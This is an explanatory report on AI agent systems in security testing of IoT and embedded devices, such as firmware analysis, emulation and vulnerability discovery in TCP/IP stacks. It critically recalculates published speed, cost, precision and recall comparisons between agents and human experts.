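# AI agents in security assessments of embedded and IoT devices: speed and results compared with expert-led testing

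## What does a security assessment of a connected device involve, and where do AI agents come in?

A security assessment of a connected device is a search for weaknesses that an attacker could use in the product or the services it relies on. Manufacturers assess their own products or pay testing laboratories to do it, and some buyers test what they purchase. The products are embedded devices, which have a built-in computer for a fixed job. An embedded device that connects to a network is an Internet of Things (IoT) device. A device's firmware is the stored software that runs it, and a firmware image is a file containing a copy of that software.

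A home security camera is a typical connected device. Its circuit board holds a processor, memory chips and often a few unlabelled contacts that factory engineers used to load and check the software. The firmware handles the video, the settings page and the network connections. The camera connects over Wi-Fi and sometimes Bluetooth, and it works with a phone app and a cloud service that passes video to the owner's phone.

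The *IoT Security Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, divides the device itself into processing units, memory, firmware (with the update mechanism as a separate item), data exchange services, and internal, physical, wireless and user interfaces. Commercial testers also look beyond the device. The security firm Rapid7 (2017) described a service that checked the mobile app against a standard list of common flaws, looked for every open network port and inspected the hardware for debugging connections. The *Internet of Things Attack (IoTA) Methodology* leaves out the manufacturer's e-mail, marketing website and customer database, though it describes testing them as vital too. A flaw in the app or cloud service can expose a camera's video just as a flaw in the camera can, so testing the firmware alone cannot show whether the whole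 product is secure.

### The stages of an expert-led assessment

Much of this work is called penetration testing, in which assessors try to defeat a system's security features within agreed limits. *ICSSPulse* (2026), a paper on a test platform for industrial control systems, gives the usual six stages, from planning through scanning, vulnerability analysis and exploitation to reporting and remediation. OWASP has a separate nine-stage methodology for firmware alone. Combining the two for a camera gives about seven stages. In expert-led testing, a human specialist decides what to examine and judges the findings, whatever tools do the work in between.

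| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The client's authorisation, aims and documents | An agreed list of parts to test, with limits |
| Obtaining the firmware | A download, a file from the manufacturer, or the camera itself | A firmware image |
| Static analysis | The firmware image | Unpacked files and a list of suspected flaws |
| Emulation | The unpacked files and facts about the hardware | A running copy of the camera's software |
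| Testing on the device | Cameras, the phone app, a cloud account | Records of real behaviour and more suspected flaws |
| Validation | The suspected flaws | Confirmed findings, with the false ones gone |
| Reporting | Confirmed findings and the testers' notes | Findings, proposed repairs and a statement of coverage |

*A Comprehensive Evaluation and Practice of System Penetration Testing* (2025) starts scoping with the client's authorisation, followed by agreement on objectives, constraints and scope, and a warning that the tests may do damage. For a camera, the client and testers agree on whether the testers may open the case, how many units they may ruin, and whether they may touch cloud servers that also hold other customers' video. Gathering documents can delay this stage. The testing firm Pen Test Partners notes that full access to documents and code lets testers cover everything the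 manufacturer has documented. But collecting the material takes the client time, many vendors still refuse to share it, and such access is very hard to get when several outside suppliers contribute to the product.

Getting the firmware can be trivial or take up a good part of the job. OWASP's list of sources includes the manufacturer, its support website, and the device itself, where testers can read the firmware through the debugging contacts. Removing the memory chip from the board is the last resort, and it isn't necessary if, for example, a camera maker posts its updates for download.

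Static analysis means examining the firmware without running it. The tester identifies the processor and operating system it was built for, unpacks the file system, and reads the start-up scripts, settings, and stored passwords and keys, followed by the compiled programs. Source code for these programs is seldom available, so the tester uses a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something a person can follow, usually without the original names. The result is a list of candidate findings, which are suspected vulnerabilities that have not been confirmed. Static methods don't need a working copy of the device, but *FlexEmu* (2025) lists false positives among their drawbacks, and each false alarm takes time to rule out later.

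Emulation is running a device's firmware on an ordinary computer that imitates the device's hardware. It lets a tester crash a camera repeatedly without damaging a real one. But the firmware depends on the camera's own image sensor, radio chip and stored settings, which the emulation may not reproduce. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FirmCure*, worked with 21 Linux-based firmware images, one of them from a TP-Link camera. Under emulation, the camera's software looped forever, waiting for a file that never appeared. Other images stopped because of a wrong processor model, broken links between files, or a check for missing hardware. With three earlier automated tools, the device's web page answered requests properly for only 9.5% to 19% of the images. For the rest, an analyst has to read the logs, guess what went wrong and try again.

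Home cameras commonly run Linux. Simpler devices built on microcontrollers (small single-chip computers) are even harder to emulate. In *SoK*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2026) tried to fuzz 4,571 microcontroller firmware samples with the published tools. Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of random input and watching for crashes. It worked on 1,580 samples (34.5%), even though the researchers counted a sample as a success if just one tool could fuzz it. On average, the tests reached about 10% of the code, so a test that finds no crashes is weak evidence that the rest is secure. Many of the crashes they did report were false.

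Testers need the real camera to find out how it pairs with the phone, what it sends over the air, and whether the contacts on its board give access to the software. They set it up on an isolated network with the app and an account, then work through its services and connectors. Each unit runs one test at a time, fairly slowly, and somebody has to restart it after a crash. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026), an account of vulnerability research at Arizona State University, describes validation on physical hardware as slow and limited by what is available. It gives emulation as the alternative, which also takes effort.

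In validation, the tester checks whether each candidate finding is real. The tester tries to reproduce it on the emulated copy or on the camera, or asks another expert to review it, and discards it if it fails. A flaw that depends on timing or an unusual setting may take many attempts to reproduce. The tester then reports the confirmed findings to the manufacturer. Reporting takes longer than it sounds, because a developer who took no part in the tests must be able to reproduce and fix each flaw.

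### Why devices are harder than web applications

A web application runs on ordinary servers and uses a protocol every tester knows. If a test breaks it, the owner can restore it from a backup. Testers often have the source code or can get it.

Manufacturers normally strip a device's software of the names and layout information that would help a reader. Li and colleagues add that manufacturers may also compress or encrypt the software, and that it has no standard format. Processors differ too. ARM is the most common design in small devices, but some use others, such as MIPS and RISC-V, and the peripherals around the processor vary by chip model and vendor. Each kind of device, with its own hardware, operating system and protocols, is called a platform, and skill on one platform carries over only partly to another.

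*APIOT* (ElZemity, Arief and colleagues, 2026) describes industrial sensors and controllers that have no operating system, no command line and only kilobytes of memory, where a camera has megabytes. They communicate in industrial protocols such as Modbus/TCP, whose messages have device-specific meanings. Testing their security is manual work for experts, who have to understand the protocol, build messages by hand and interpret the replies.

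Testers may also have little hardware to work with, such as two cameras, or one controller that costs thousands and must be returned. Removing a chip can destroy the board, and a failed attempt to write new firmware can leave a device permanently unable to start.

However, many devices, including cameras, have a web page for their settings, which is similar to the web applications that testers and language models already work with. Hong and colleagues regard such pages as the most critical attack surface in IoT firmware.

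### What an agent is, and which stages suit it

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers and defined agents similarly. A bare model returns one response to one prompt, while an agent repeatedly observes, acts and reasons about the outcome. They also found that researchers use the term inconsistently, some for a single model with tools and others for a team of models that plan, execute and criticise, with shared memory.

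An agent system is one or more agents together with the software that gives them tools, memory and instructions. Published successes are achieved by the whole system, not by the agents alone. For example, Bajaj and colleagues found that their agents were less effective on firmware when they didn't have reverse-engineering tools (programs that recover readable code from compiled software).

An AI agent's general workflow has five phases. The agent surveys the target, narrows the search to the likeliest parts and kinds of flaw, forms hypotheses, and tests them. It revises or drops the hypotheses that fail and takes those that hold forward to reporting or repair. A human tester does much the same between scoping and the report.

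In the group's firmware work, the agent first identified the open-source components in the image. It then considered whether publicly known flaws in those components were still present, proposed new ones, and planned how to check them. In one case it reported a Bluetooth encryption vulnerability because the firmware contained blank keys. A human operator insisted on a check, and captured radio traffic showed that the device was not using encryption at all and that its configuration never activated the code in question. The agent withdrew the finding. When the researchers asked for vulnerabilities without this loop of proposing and checking, they got ungrounded guesses. These are one group's impressions of products it has not named, with no counts for the firmware work, so they illustrate the loop but are weak evidence of how well it works.

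An agent can take on static analysis and the study of manuals and earlier reports, which are nearly all reading, and it can draft the final report. It can also take on emulation, where the analyst's work is reading error logs and editing files. Hong and colleagues gave that stage to a system of agents, which brought 19 of the 21 images (90.5%) to a working web page, including the TP-Link camera's. On the six images for which they published costs, a run took between 13 and 27 minutes and averaged about $2.18 in model fees. They estimated that debugging the same failures manually would take several hours per image, but they did not time anyone doing it. The agents ran out of allotted attempts on the other two images, which came from newer, more complex routers.

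Other stages require a person to handle the device. Somebody has to open the camera, connect to the board, press the reset button and place a radio receiver next to it. The Arizona State agent needed the researchers to handle the hardware while it loaded software. It also asked them to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, a device that records radio traffic, and recommended brands and models.

Network testing falls between the two. A person has to plug the camera in and connect it to a network, but the rest of the work consists of sending messages and reading replies. *ALIoTh* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for this part. Its test laboratory contains an IP camera, a smart plug and a gateway for device messages, all with known vulnerabilities. The planned tests start with the attacker already on the local network and do not cover the circuit board. The experiments were still under way at publication,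 so the paper reports no results.

### Finding vulnerabilities and assessing a product

Vulnerability discovery succeeds if it finds one real flaw. In a full assessment, testers must also report what they covered and what they found to be sound, because a manufacturer deciding whether to ship a camera needs that information as well as the flaws.

Public standards define what an assessment should cover. One is *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), usually called EN 303 645, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI. It covers products such as smart cameras. Its thirteen groups of security provisions include a ban on universal default passwords and rules on vulnerability reports, software updates, secure communication and the deletion of user data. Further provisions deal with data protection. According to ETSI's *Consumer IoT Security*, manufacturers must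 meet every requirement and record a reason for each recommendation they do not follow. A companion specification, TS 103 701, sets out how a laboratory or the manufacturer should assess a product against the provisions.

Finding a serious flaw in the camera's settings page is valuable, but it is only a small part of an assessment against that list. It doesn't show whether the camera accepts forged updates or whether an owner can erase old recordings. Some provisions concern the company more than the device. For example, firmware analysis cannot establish whether the manufacturer has a working process for answering people who report vulnerabilities.

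A camera could meet every provision of EN 303 645 and still be compromised by a determined specialist working on its hardware. The standard is a baseline against elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses, and ETSI does not intend it to cover prolonged or sophisticated attacks, or attackers with sustained physical access. OWASP's *IoT Security Testing Guide* offers another way to demonstrate coverage. It lists test cases for each component of a device, which also makes results from different testing teams easier to compare.

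An agent's negative results are hard to interpret. If an agent reports nothing about the camera's update mechanism, it may have examined the mechanism thoroughly and found no fault, or it may never have looked. To tell which, a client needs the record of what the agent tried. Nie and colleagues raise a similar concern about published evaluations of security agents. They note that success at the final task does not show whether an agent used its evidence faithfully or stayed within scope.

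## How is an agent's effort compared with an expert's?

Comparisons between agents and experts measure effort in four ways. Elapsed time is the clock time from start to finish, including nights, regardless of how many people or agents are working. Person-hours are the total hours worked by all the people involved. Machine hours are the same total for agents, so ten agents running for four hours use 40 machine hours. Cost can mean the full cost of the job or only the model fees.

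The speed-up ratio is the expert's time divided by the agent's time for the same result. A ratio of 10 means the agent needed a tenth of the expert's time, and a ratio below 1 means the agent was slower. It is easy to compare times for different results by mistake. If an agent solves seven of ten tasks quickly and fails at the rest, a ratio based on the seven leaves out the hours somebody must still spend on the other three.

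The ratio of expert effort to agent effort on one project can vary widely with how effort is measured. Suppose a manufacturer wants a router's firmware assessed (all numbers here are invented). Two specialists start at nine on Monday, work eight-hour days at $100 an hour each, and finish at five on Friday with seven confirmed flaws. Alternatively, one specialist spends two hours preparing an agent system, ten agents run for four hours at $10 per machine hour, and the specialist then spends 14 hours checking their findings. This work finishes at one o'clock on Wednesday with the same seven flaws.

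| Quantity compared | Specialists alone | Agent system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, whole project | 104 hours | 52 hours | 2 |
| Elapsed time, counting only the agents' run | 104 hours | 4 hours | 26 |
| Person-hours against machine hours | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| Person-hours on both sides | 80 | 16 | 5 |
| Money, all costs | $8,000 | $2,000 | 4 |
| Money, counting only model fees | $8,000 | $400 | 20 |

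The arithmetic is right in every row, but the ratio of 26 compares four hours of computing with a working week, nights included, and omits the specialist's 16 hours. Using 20 agents would halve the run and raise the ratio to 52, but the job would finish only two hours sooner. The elapsed time of the whole project is a better guide for a manufacturer with a shipping date, while person-hours are better for a testing firm short of specialists, because its specialists' hours limit how many jobs it can accept.

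### The cost of building the system

The router example treats the agent system as if it already existed. Somebody had to connect the tools, write the instructions, try the system on practice targets and throw away the versions that failed. If building it takes B hours, and the system then assesses n targets at t hours each, the true effort per target is:

B/n + t

Suppose that the system took 600 person-hours to build and that each router takes 16 more, as above. The first router then takes 616 person-hours in total, compared with 80 for the two specialists. The average falls to 136 per router after five routers and to 76 after ten, when it first drops below the specialists' 80. After 100 routers it is 22, which gives a speed-up ratio of 3.6. The ratio approaches 5 as the number of routers grows but never reaches it. In general, if the system takes B person-hours to build and t to assess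 each device, and an expert-led assessment takes E, the system saves effort overall once the number of devices, n, exceeds B/(E − t), which here is 9.4.

Only targets that the system can handle without changes count towards n. If a team needs another 200 hours to adapt it from routers to industrial controllers, those hours belong in B. Expert testing also relies on earlier preparation and equipment, such as training, laboratory tools and scripts kept from previous jobs, and comparisons usually ignore those as well.

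### Measuring the findings

A speed-up ratio means little without some measure of the quality of the results. A program that flagged every line of a router's code as suspicious would finish in seconds, faster than any expert.

Much of the human work in an agent-led assessment depends on precision, the share of candidate findings that prove real. Suppose the ten agents reported 28 candidates and seven were real, a precision of 25%. At half an hour each, checking them took the specialist's 14 hours. At 50% precision, the same seven real findings would have come from 14 candidates, which would have taken seven hours to check, and the person-hours ratio would have risen from 5 to almost 9.

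Recall is the share of a device's known vulnerabilities that a test finds. If the router was running old firmware with ten published flaws, and the seven the agents found were among them, recall was 70%. Measuring recall requires a list of known flaws, which exists only if researchers planted them or chose software whose flaws were already public. Public flaws may have been in the model's training data, so finding them is weaker evidence of the agent's ability than discovering new ones.

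Nobody has a complete list of a new product's vulnerabilities, so a reviewer can check every finding a system delivers but not what it missed. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, therefore grade systems by precision and record recall separately. They call a system's precision "expert" if its findings hold up as often as an expert's. Where nobody has published a rate for experts, they require about nine findings in ten to hold up.

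Findings also differ in severity, which testers commonly score from 0 to 10 on a public scale called CVSS. Nie and colleagues point out that two vulnerabilities can count equally as successes but differ greatly in practical impact. They suggest using the reward a company pays for a report as a rough measure of importance, though only two of the 100 papers they surveyed used such a measure.

The novelty of the findings matters at least as much, as one expert-led study shows. *BRIDGE:BREAK* (2026) examined serial-to-IP converters, which connect older industrial and medical equipment to modern networks. It was published by Forescout, a security company that sells monitoring for connected devices. Forescout's researchers first ran an automatic analysis of firmware from five vendors. According to Forescout, the average image contained 2,467 known vulnerabilities, nearly all in the Linux kernel.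 The researchers then analysed three devices manually and found 22 new vulnerabilities, some of which let an attacker take full control of the device. A system that stopped after the first step would report over a hundred times as many vulnerabilities per image as the researchers discovered in total, but all of them would already be known.

### Where the expert's figure comes from

Data on experts' effort are often weaker than data on agents' effort. In the survey by Nie and colleagues, published in August 2026, 12% of the papers compared agents with humans, while 36% compared them with conventional security tools and 28% with other agent systems. A quarter of the papers reported time, and about a third reported precision, recall or a score that combines them. The human comparisons covered many kinds of security task, and the people included competition players and educators as well as professional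 testers. Only 7% of the papers tested agents on compiled software, the form most firmware comes in, so comparisons with device testers must be even rarer.

The strongest baseline comes from measuring people on the same task as the agent, with the same target, tools and rule for when the job is done. One paper in the survey compared agents with professional penetration testers in this way on success, time and cost, for the narrow task of gaining higher permissions on a computer already broken into. A few later trials have put agents alongside professional testers on broader work. Even this baseline depends on who takes part. Nie and colleagues call human comparisons valuable but hard to standardise, because expertise varies and people use strategies they never write down. Agents also vary between runs, and the survey recommends reporting that variation along with elapsed time and monetary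 cost.

The next basis for comparison is a team's own record of earlier work. It gives the actual hours spent by known specialists, but the earlier target was usually different, and the team has learned from that work since. The nearest example among device studies is Forescout's figure for networking software, a reduction from about nine months to 90 hours, reported by Sugue (2026) in *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours*.

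### Competition times

Times from security competitions rank third. In a "capture the flag" contest, players prove they have solved a puzzle by finding a piece of text hidden in it. Many times are available, and the best players are very good. However, players know that every puzzle has a solution, whereas a camera or router may have no flaw that a tester can exploit.

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, used such times to test the open-source agent framework of the same name, developed by the robot-security company Alias Robotics. Across 54 challenges, they reported that CAI was 11 times faster and 156 times cheaper overall than the best human on each challenge. The ratio of human time to agent time varied by category, from 938 in forensics to 0.47 in cryptography, where the agents took about twice as long as people.

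The human times behind these ratios are odd. People supposedly needed almost ten days in total for the challenges graded "very easy", but only about three hours for the single one graded "insane". More than half of the challenges came from Hack The Box, a training platform, and for those the human figure was the "first blood" time, meaning the time until the first player or team solved the challenge. For one very easy challenge, that was four days and 19 hours, compared with 19 seconds for CAI, most likely because the clock ran while nobody was working on it.

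Three very easy puzzles with times like this make up 64% of all the human time in the comparison. Without them, the overall ratio falls from 11 to about 4. The same thing happens within the 18 small Hack The Box challenges. The ratio of the total times is 346, but the median of the 18 individual ratios is only about 4.5. (The clock can also err in the other direction: one forensics puzzle has a human time of ten seconds.)

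The group also ran CAI on 11 Hack The Box machines, which are complete simulated computers that players take over in several steps. The ratio was 0.59 on these machines, and the agents were slower than the first human solver on ten of the 11. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider the machines the more realistic test because players compete much harder on them. The machines are also closer to a device assessment, which rarely consists of one isolated puzzle.

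One researcher supervised many of these runs at once, and the paper suggests that CAI could finish all 11 machines in parallel within six hours, compared with 16 hours for the best human teams. But the 16 hours is a sum of separate times. If the human solvers had also worked in parallel, the slowest would have finished in six hours and 16 minutes, 20 minutes after CAI.

The cost ratio has the same weakness. The researchers calculated human cost by multiplying the recorded times by an hourly rate of $48.54, so the 19-second puzzle counts as roughly $5,600 of labour. For the agents, they counted only model fees, although people helped on some challenges. They also chose the best combination of model and agent design for each challenge, which a tester facing an unfamiliar device could not do in advance. However, comparing the agents with the fastest player in a competition puts them at a disadvantage,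 because that player is much harder to beat than an average professional.

It is just as hard to judge quality from the group's trial on bug bounties, schemes in which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Non-professionals and professionals each used CAI for a week. The non-professionals reported six bugs. The platform HackerOne marked two as duplicates, classed one as only informative and rejected another, and a fifth was already in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The professionals reported four, of which one was out of scope and three were still awaiting review. The group concludes that non-professionals found significant bugs "at rates comparable to experts". The number of reports supports this, but the results don't establish it for confirmed, new vulnerabilities. Since everyone used CAI, the trial also cannot show how much time CAI saved.

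These runs used models from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. A later paper on CAI, *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), repeats the 54-challenge comparison but gives a far smaller lead for the 2025 competition season, when CAI solved challenges "37% faster than elite human teams". That is a ratio of about 1.4 if the percentage refers to speed, or 1.6 if it refers to time saved. CAI came sixth among more than 1,200 teams in a contest on industrial control systems that season.

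### Cisco's eight years

An estimate made after the fact is the weakest baseline because nobody measured the human effort. Hong and colleagues, for example, estimated that repairing a firmware image manually takes "several hours". In June 2026 the network equipment maker Cisco published a much larger estimate. It had used AI models to scan 1.8 billion lines of code from across its products in eight weeks, and it said the same job would have taken its security research team eight years.

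Going from eight years to eight weeks is a 52-fold reduction in elapsed time. Cisco's post doesn't show how the company calculated the eight years or give the size of the team. Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era* (2026) attributes the figure to Cisco. The page for *Eight Years to Eight Weeks* (2026), a podcast by the law firm Mayer Brown with a Cisco director, calls it "estimated".

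It is unclear what the estimate covers. Eight years contain about 2,000 working days, so the team would have had to get through 900,000 lines a day. Even with 100 people, each would have to cover 9,000 lines a day, and nobody reviews code closely at that pace. The estimate is presumably based on heavy use of automated tools or a lighter kind of check, but then the eight years and the eight weeks may not describe the same job. The eight-year project was also never a real alternative, because, as Cisco explains, security teams used to choose which parts of the code to assess according to risk and left the rest.

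Cisco reports a false-positive rate below 3%. If that is a share of the reported findings, precision was above 97%, which would be remarkable at this scale. But human experts help validate each finding, so the rate may have been measured after they removed false positives. The post does not give the experts' hours, the number or severity of the vulnerabilities, or any measure of recall.

Agents probably still offer a large gain. According to Cisco, older static-analysis tools often produced one useful finding per 10,000 warnings. At a minute per warning, an analyst would need about 167 hours to find it. Wider coverage with far fewer false alarms is a more believable benefit than the ratio of 52.

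The eight weeks also don't include the time spent building the system. Cisco's developers put years of the security group's knowledge into it, including test equipment, research notes and rules for deciding what to examine first, and tested it with six models. A company starting without that material would have a much larger B.

### How long do expert-led device studies take?

Recorded hours from published expert-led studies would be a good baseline for devices, but they are hard to find. Neither Forescout's blog post nor its press release on BRIDGE:BREAK gives the hours worked or the number of people involved. They do give the scope and results, including eight new vulnerabilities in Lantronix products and 14 in Silex products.

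Forescout has described two similar studies. SUN:DOWN found nearly 50 flaws in solar inverters, and DRAY:BREAK found 14 in DrayTek routers. A later Forescout post says all three studies required reverse engineering, firmware analysis, finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits and working out how to detect attacks, but it gives no hours for any of them. Even a published total would have to be broken down by task before it could be compared with the running time of an agent that only looks for vulnerabilities.

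Publication dates don't show how long the testing took. Researchers normally report a flaw privately and give the manufacturer time to fix it, commonly 90 days according to Lbath and colleagues, before they publish the details. A study published in April may have taken three weeks of testing or most of the previous year.

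## How did agents compare with experts on the network software inside devices?

In November 2026, Forescout published a study in which an agent system searched for vulnerabilities in ten TCP/IP stacks, network software that many devices share. The system took 90 hours. Forescout compared this with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in Project Memoria, an investigation its researchers led in 2020 and 2021 that included seven of the ten stacks.

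A TCP/IP stack is the code that lets a device communicate over a network. It splits outgoing data into packets, reassembles incoming packets and tracks each connection. Device makers often take a stack from an open-source project or a supplier, so one programming mistake can end up in printers, infusion pumps and industrial controllers from many companies. *Automated 0-day discovery in 2021*, a talk by dos Santos and Menashe (2021), gives further reasons to study stacks. The code is often very old, handles messages from outside and tends to run with high privileges. Many products also lack a component list, so a fix to the stack may never reach the devices that contain it.

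### What the experts did in Project Memoria

The project grew out of Forescout's work with the security firm JSOF on Ripple20, a set of 19 vulnerabilities in the Treck stack. According to *Project Memoria*, Forescout's report on the whole investigation, its researchers suspected in May 2020 that many other stacks had similar problems. Their first study, AMNESIA:33, found 33 flaws in four open-source stacks. Forescout explains in a closing post that the team applied what it had learned from that study to other stacks.

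SecurityWeek's *Nearly 100 TCP/IP Stack Vulnerabilities Found During 18-Month Research Project* reports that researchers found 97 vulnerabilities in 14 TCP/IP stacks over 18 months. They found none in a fifteenth stack, lwIP. The total includes 19 vulnerabilities from Ripple20; the work that followed found the other 78.

The experts used both fuzzing and manual analysis, according to Daniel dos Santos (2023), who leads research at Forescout. Their fuzzing tools kept the inputs that reached new parts of the code. Their manual analysis included a search for variants of mistakes the team already knew.

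The number of people who took part is harder to establish. Forescout's *AMNESIA:33* names four authors, and Forescout's *Vulnerability Research* page shows that JSOF and another security firm, JFrog, worked on some phases. Neither fact reveals how many hours anyone spent.

### How the agent system worked

Forescout's new study tested what generally available models could do on a limited budget. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a three-stage system built around Anthropic's Claude models and existing security tools.

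Code scanners first searched the stacks for patterns that often indicate a mistake. The researchers wrote 32 scanning rules based on records of their earlier investigations, then reviewed and refined the rules. Some rules searched for code that copies more data than fits in a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory. If the code uses the length stated in an incoming message without checking it against the buffer's size, any excess data overwrites adjacent memory. That can crash the device or, at worst, let an attacker take control. Other rules searched for different ways of mishandling data from the network.

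Code that matches a rule may not be exploitable, because another part of the program may already have checked the length, or outside messages may never reach that code. In the second stage, agents therefore examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit the suspect code. Tracing data through a program this way takes a human analyst a long time.

Finally, the system tried to run the software and produce a test that triggered the problem, and the researchers could step in to guide it. A test that makes the program fail is much stronger evidence than an argument based on reading the code, which may have been misread.

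### What the system found

The automated process produced 362 initial findings, or 312 after removing duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of these, including 66 new flaws. Of the new flaws, 34 (52%) were rated high or critical in severity.

Of the 312 candidate flaws, 99 were confirmed, a precision of about 32%. Lbath and colleagues expect nine in ten at expert level, but the 32% describes candidates before validation, and Forescout did not pass them all on to manufacturers. The true figure may be slightly higher, since some of the 213 unconfirmed candidates could be real flaws that nobody managed to demonstrate.

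The study's totals give the following averages:

| | Per candidate (312) | Per confirmed flaw (99) | Per new flaw (66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation time, from 80 hours | 15 minutes | 48 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Model cost, from $1,200 | $3.85 | $12.12 | $18.18 |
| Model cost, from $2,300 | $7.37 | $23.23 | $34.85 |

Automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation about 80, so even a model that finished instantly would have cut the total time by only 11%. Better precision would have saved more time. If the same 99 flaws had come from 198 candidates (50% precision), validation at the same pace would have taken about 51 hours.

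Fifteen minutes is a short time to decide whether a flaw in embedded software is real, so either the system's own tests did much of the checking or the researchers could dismiss many candidates quickly. The 80 hours may therefore mix human and machine time, which would affect the speed-up ratio.

Skipping validation would only have shifted the work to someone else. In ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns*, dos Santos says AI tools also report many problems that are not real vulnerabilities, and manufacturers struggle to sort through them.

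The model fees were small. Automated code inspection cost $935, or $2.58 per initial finding according to Sugue. The total is a range because the researchers estimated the cost of the tests that ran the software. Labour probably cost more than the models. At $100 an hour, the invented rate from the router example, 80 hours of specialist time would cost $8,000. Each confirmed flaw would then have cost between $93 and $104, which is still low for a vulnerability in widely used software.

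### Recalculating the speed-up

One person working 160 hours a month would work 1,440 hours in nine months, 16 times the system's 90 hours. Counting every hour in those nine months, about 6,570, raises the ratio to 73, but that includes the experts' nights and weekends.

The difference in elapsed time is similar. If one specialist did all the validation in 40-hour weeks, the new project would take just over two weeks, compared with 39 weeks for the old one, a ratio of about 19.

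The ratio of 16 assumes one full-time expert. With two it would be 32, and with four it would be 64. AMNESIA:33 has four authors, and if each spent a quarter of their time on code analysis, the ratio would be 16 again. The person-hours on the agent side are also uncertain. If two people both worked throughout the 80 hours of validation, they put in 160 person-hours, and the ratio for a single manual expert drops to 8.5.

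The 90 hours also exclude the time spent building the system. According to Pogorelec, that work meant developing the scanning rules, preparing environments in which the software could run, and refining the agents' instructions. The table below shows how the ratio changes if this took one, three or six person-months. These build times are assumptions, and each row counts the whole build time toward this one project.

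| Manual team over nine months | No build time | 160 hours | 480 hours | 960 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, half-time | 8 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| One person, full-time | 16 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Two people, full-time | 32 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Four people, full-time | 64 | 23 | 10.1 | 5.5 |

The ratio is between 2.5 and 23 for one to four full-time experts and one to three months spent building the system. With a single full-time expert, the system would have saved no effort on this project if building it had taken 1,350 hours, or more than eight months.

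Using the system on more stacks would raise the ratio, but an environment that runs one stack may not run another, particularly one written for a different operating system or processor.

### How fair is the comparison?

It is also unclear whether the nine months were recorded or estimated. Pogorelec describes them as manual code analysis during Project Memoria, which suggests a record of past work. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, describes them as the researchers' estimate of how long the same workload would have taken without AI. Both could be right if Forescout looked back at an 18-month project and estimated how much of it was code analysis. Such an estimate would be better than a guess, because the same firm did both jobs, but less reliable than a record of the hours worked.

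The two projects also covered different software. Project Memoria looked at 14 stacks, or 15 with lwIP, and the new study looked at ten. If the nine months covered 14 stacks, a single full-time expert would have spent about 103 hours on each. The agent system took nine hours per stack, so the ratio of expert time to agent time falls from 16 to about 11. But stacks differ a good deal in size and quality, and three of the ten were not in Project Memoria.

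The most important difference is what the researchers knew when they started. In 2020 they knew about Ripple20 and suspected that other stacks had the same problems. By 2026 they had records of several investigations, which they used to write the 32 rules. Experts with the same rules and scanners, but no agents, would surely have needed less than nine months. Both the agents and the earlier research therefore saved time, and comparing 2021 with 2026 cannot show how much each contributed. A third trial in which experts worked through the scanners' results by hand could show this.

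In another respect, the comparison may be unfair to the agents. Fuzzing was a large part of Project Memoria's method, and the flaws it found count towards the project's total. If the nine months cover only manual code analysis, they leave out the time the experts spent preparing and running the fuzzing tools.

Forescout sells device security products, so it also has a commercial interest in the result. Its chief executive, Barry Mainz, said in response to the study that containing risk had to take priority over patching. At least some of the findings have outside support, since Siemens has identified affected building automation controllers in three of its product lines, but the nine-month figure has none.

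### How many known flaws did the system find again?

The agent system missed many of the flaws that people had already found. Sugue reports that it rediscovered 40% of the previously known vulnerabilities in the selected stacks. The 99 confirmed flaws include 33 that were already known. If those 33 are the 40%, there were about 83 known flaws to find, and the system missed about 50. (The known flaws may include some from outside Project Memoria, so its recall for Memoria's flaws alone could be somewhat different.)

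This recall is low, considering how much help the system had. The researchers had based the scanning rules on earlier investigations, so the system searched for the kinds of mistake experts had already found in these stacks. Forescout had also published its Memoria findings years before, and they may have been in the models' training data. Recall could well be lower on unfamiliar software. Reliance on rules may explain part of the gap, because a flaw that matches no pattern would probably never reach the agents.

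The earlier researchers also missed many flaws. Of the 149 flaws in total (83 already known and 66 new), the agent system found about two-thirds and earlier work found a little over half. But some of the new flaws may be in the three stacks that Project Memoria never covered, so the fairest measure of what the agents added is the number of new flaws in the seven stacks that experts had already searched.

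SecurityWeek reported that some stack developers had fixed vulnerabilities without giving them public identifiers, and that other people tended to rediscover them later. A few of the 66 flaws could likewise have been new to the public but already known to developers.

Comparing the time per new flaw partly corrects for the different results. All the Memoria flaws were new when the researchers found them. There were 78 excluding Ripple20, and one full-time expert's 1,440 hours come to 18.5 hours per flaw. The agent system took 1.4 hours for each of its 66, so the expert figure is about 13.5 times as high. This comparison is also rough, since fuzzing tools and outside partners contributed to the 78, but it suggests that the agents' speed gain is not simply the result of a less thorough search.

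Because of its low recall, a manufacturer that relied on this system alone would have missed most of the flaws that experts had already found. That is a reason to use the agents in addition to a manual review. Dos Santos said that AI "did not eliminate the need for expert vulnerability researchers", though he thought it had greatly compressed their work.

### From a stack to a finished device

The study is good evidence that agents can find real flaws in embedded network code, cheaply and in large numbers, when experts prepare the search and check the results. A flaw in the code may not affect a finished device, because the manufacturer may have left out that part of the stack, changed the code or switched off the service that uses it. Even if the flaw is present, the device's memory layout and protections help determine whether an attacker can do more than crash it.

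Somebody has to settle these questions for each product, which takes much longer than 90 hours. Vendors other than Siemens were still investigating when the new study came out. Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws to vendors and maintainers, and some of the other 12 may be in discontinued, unsupported products.

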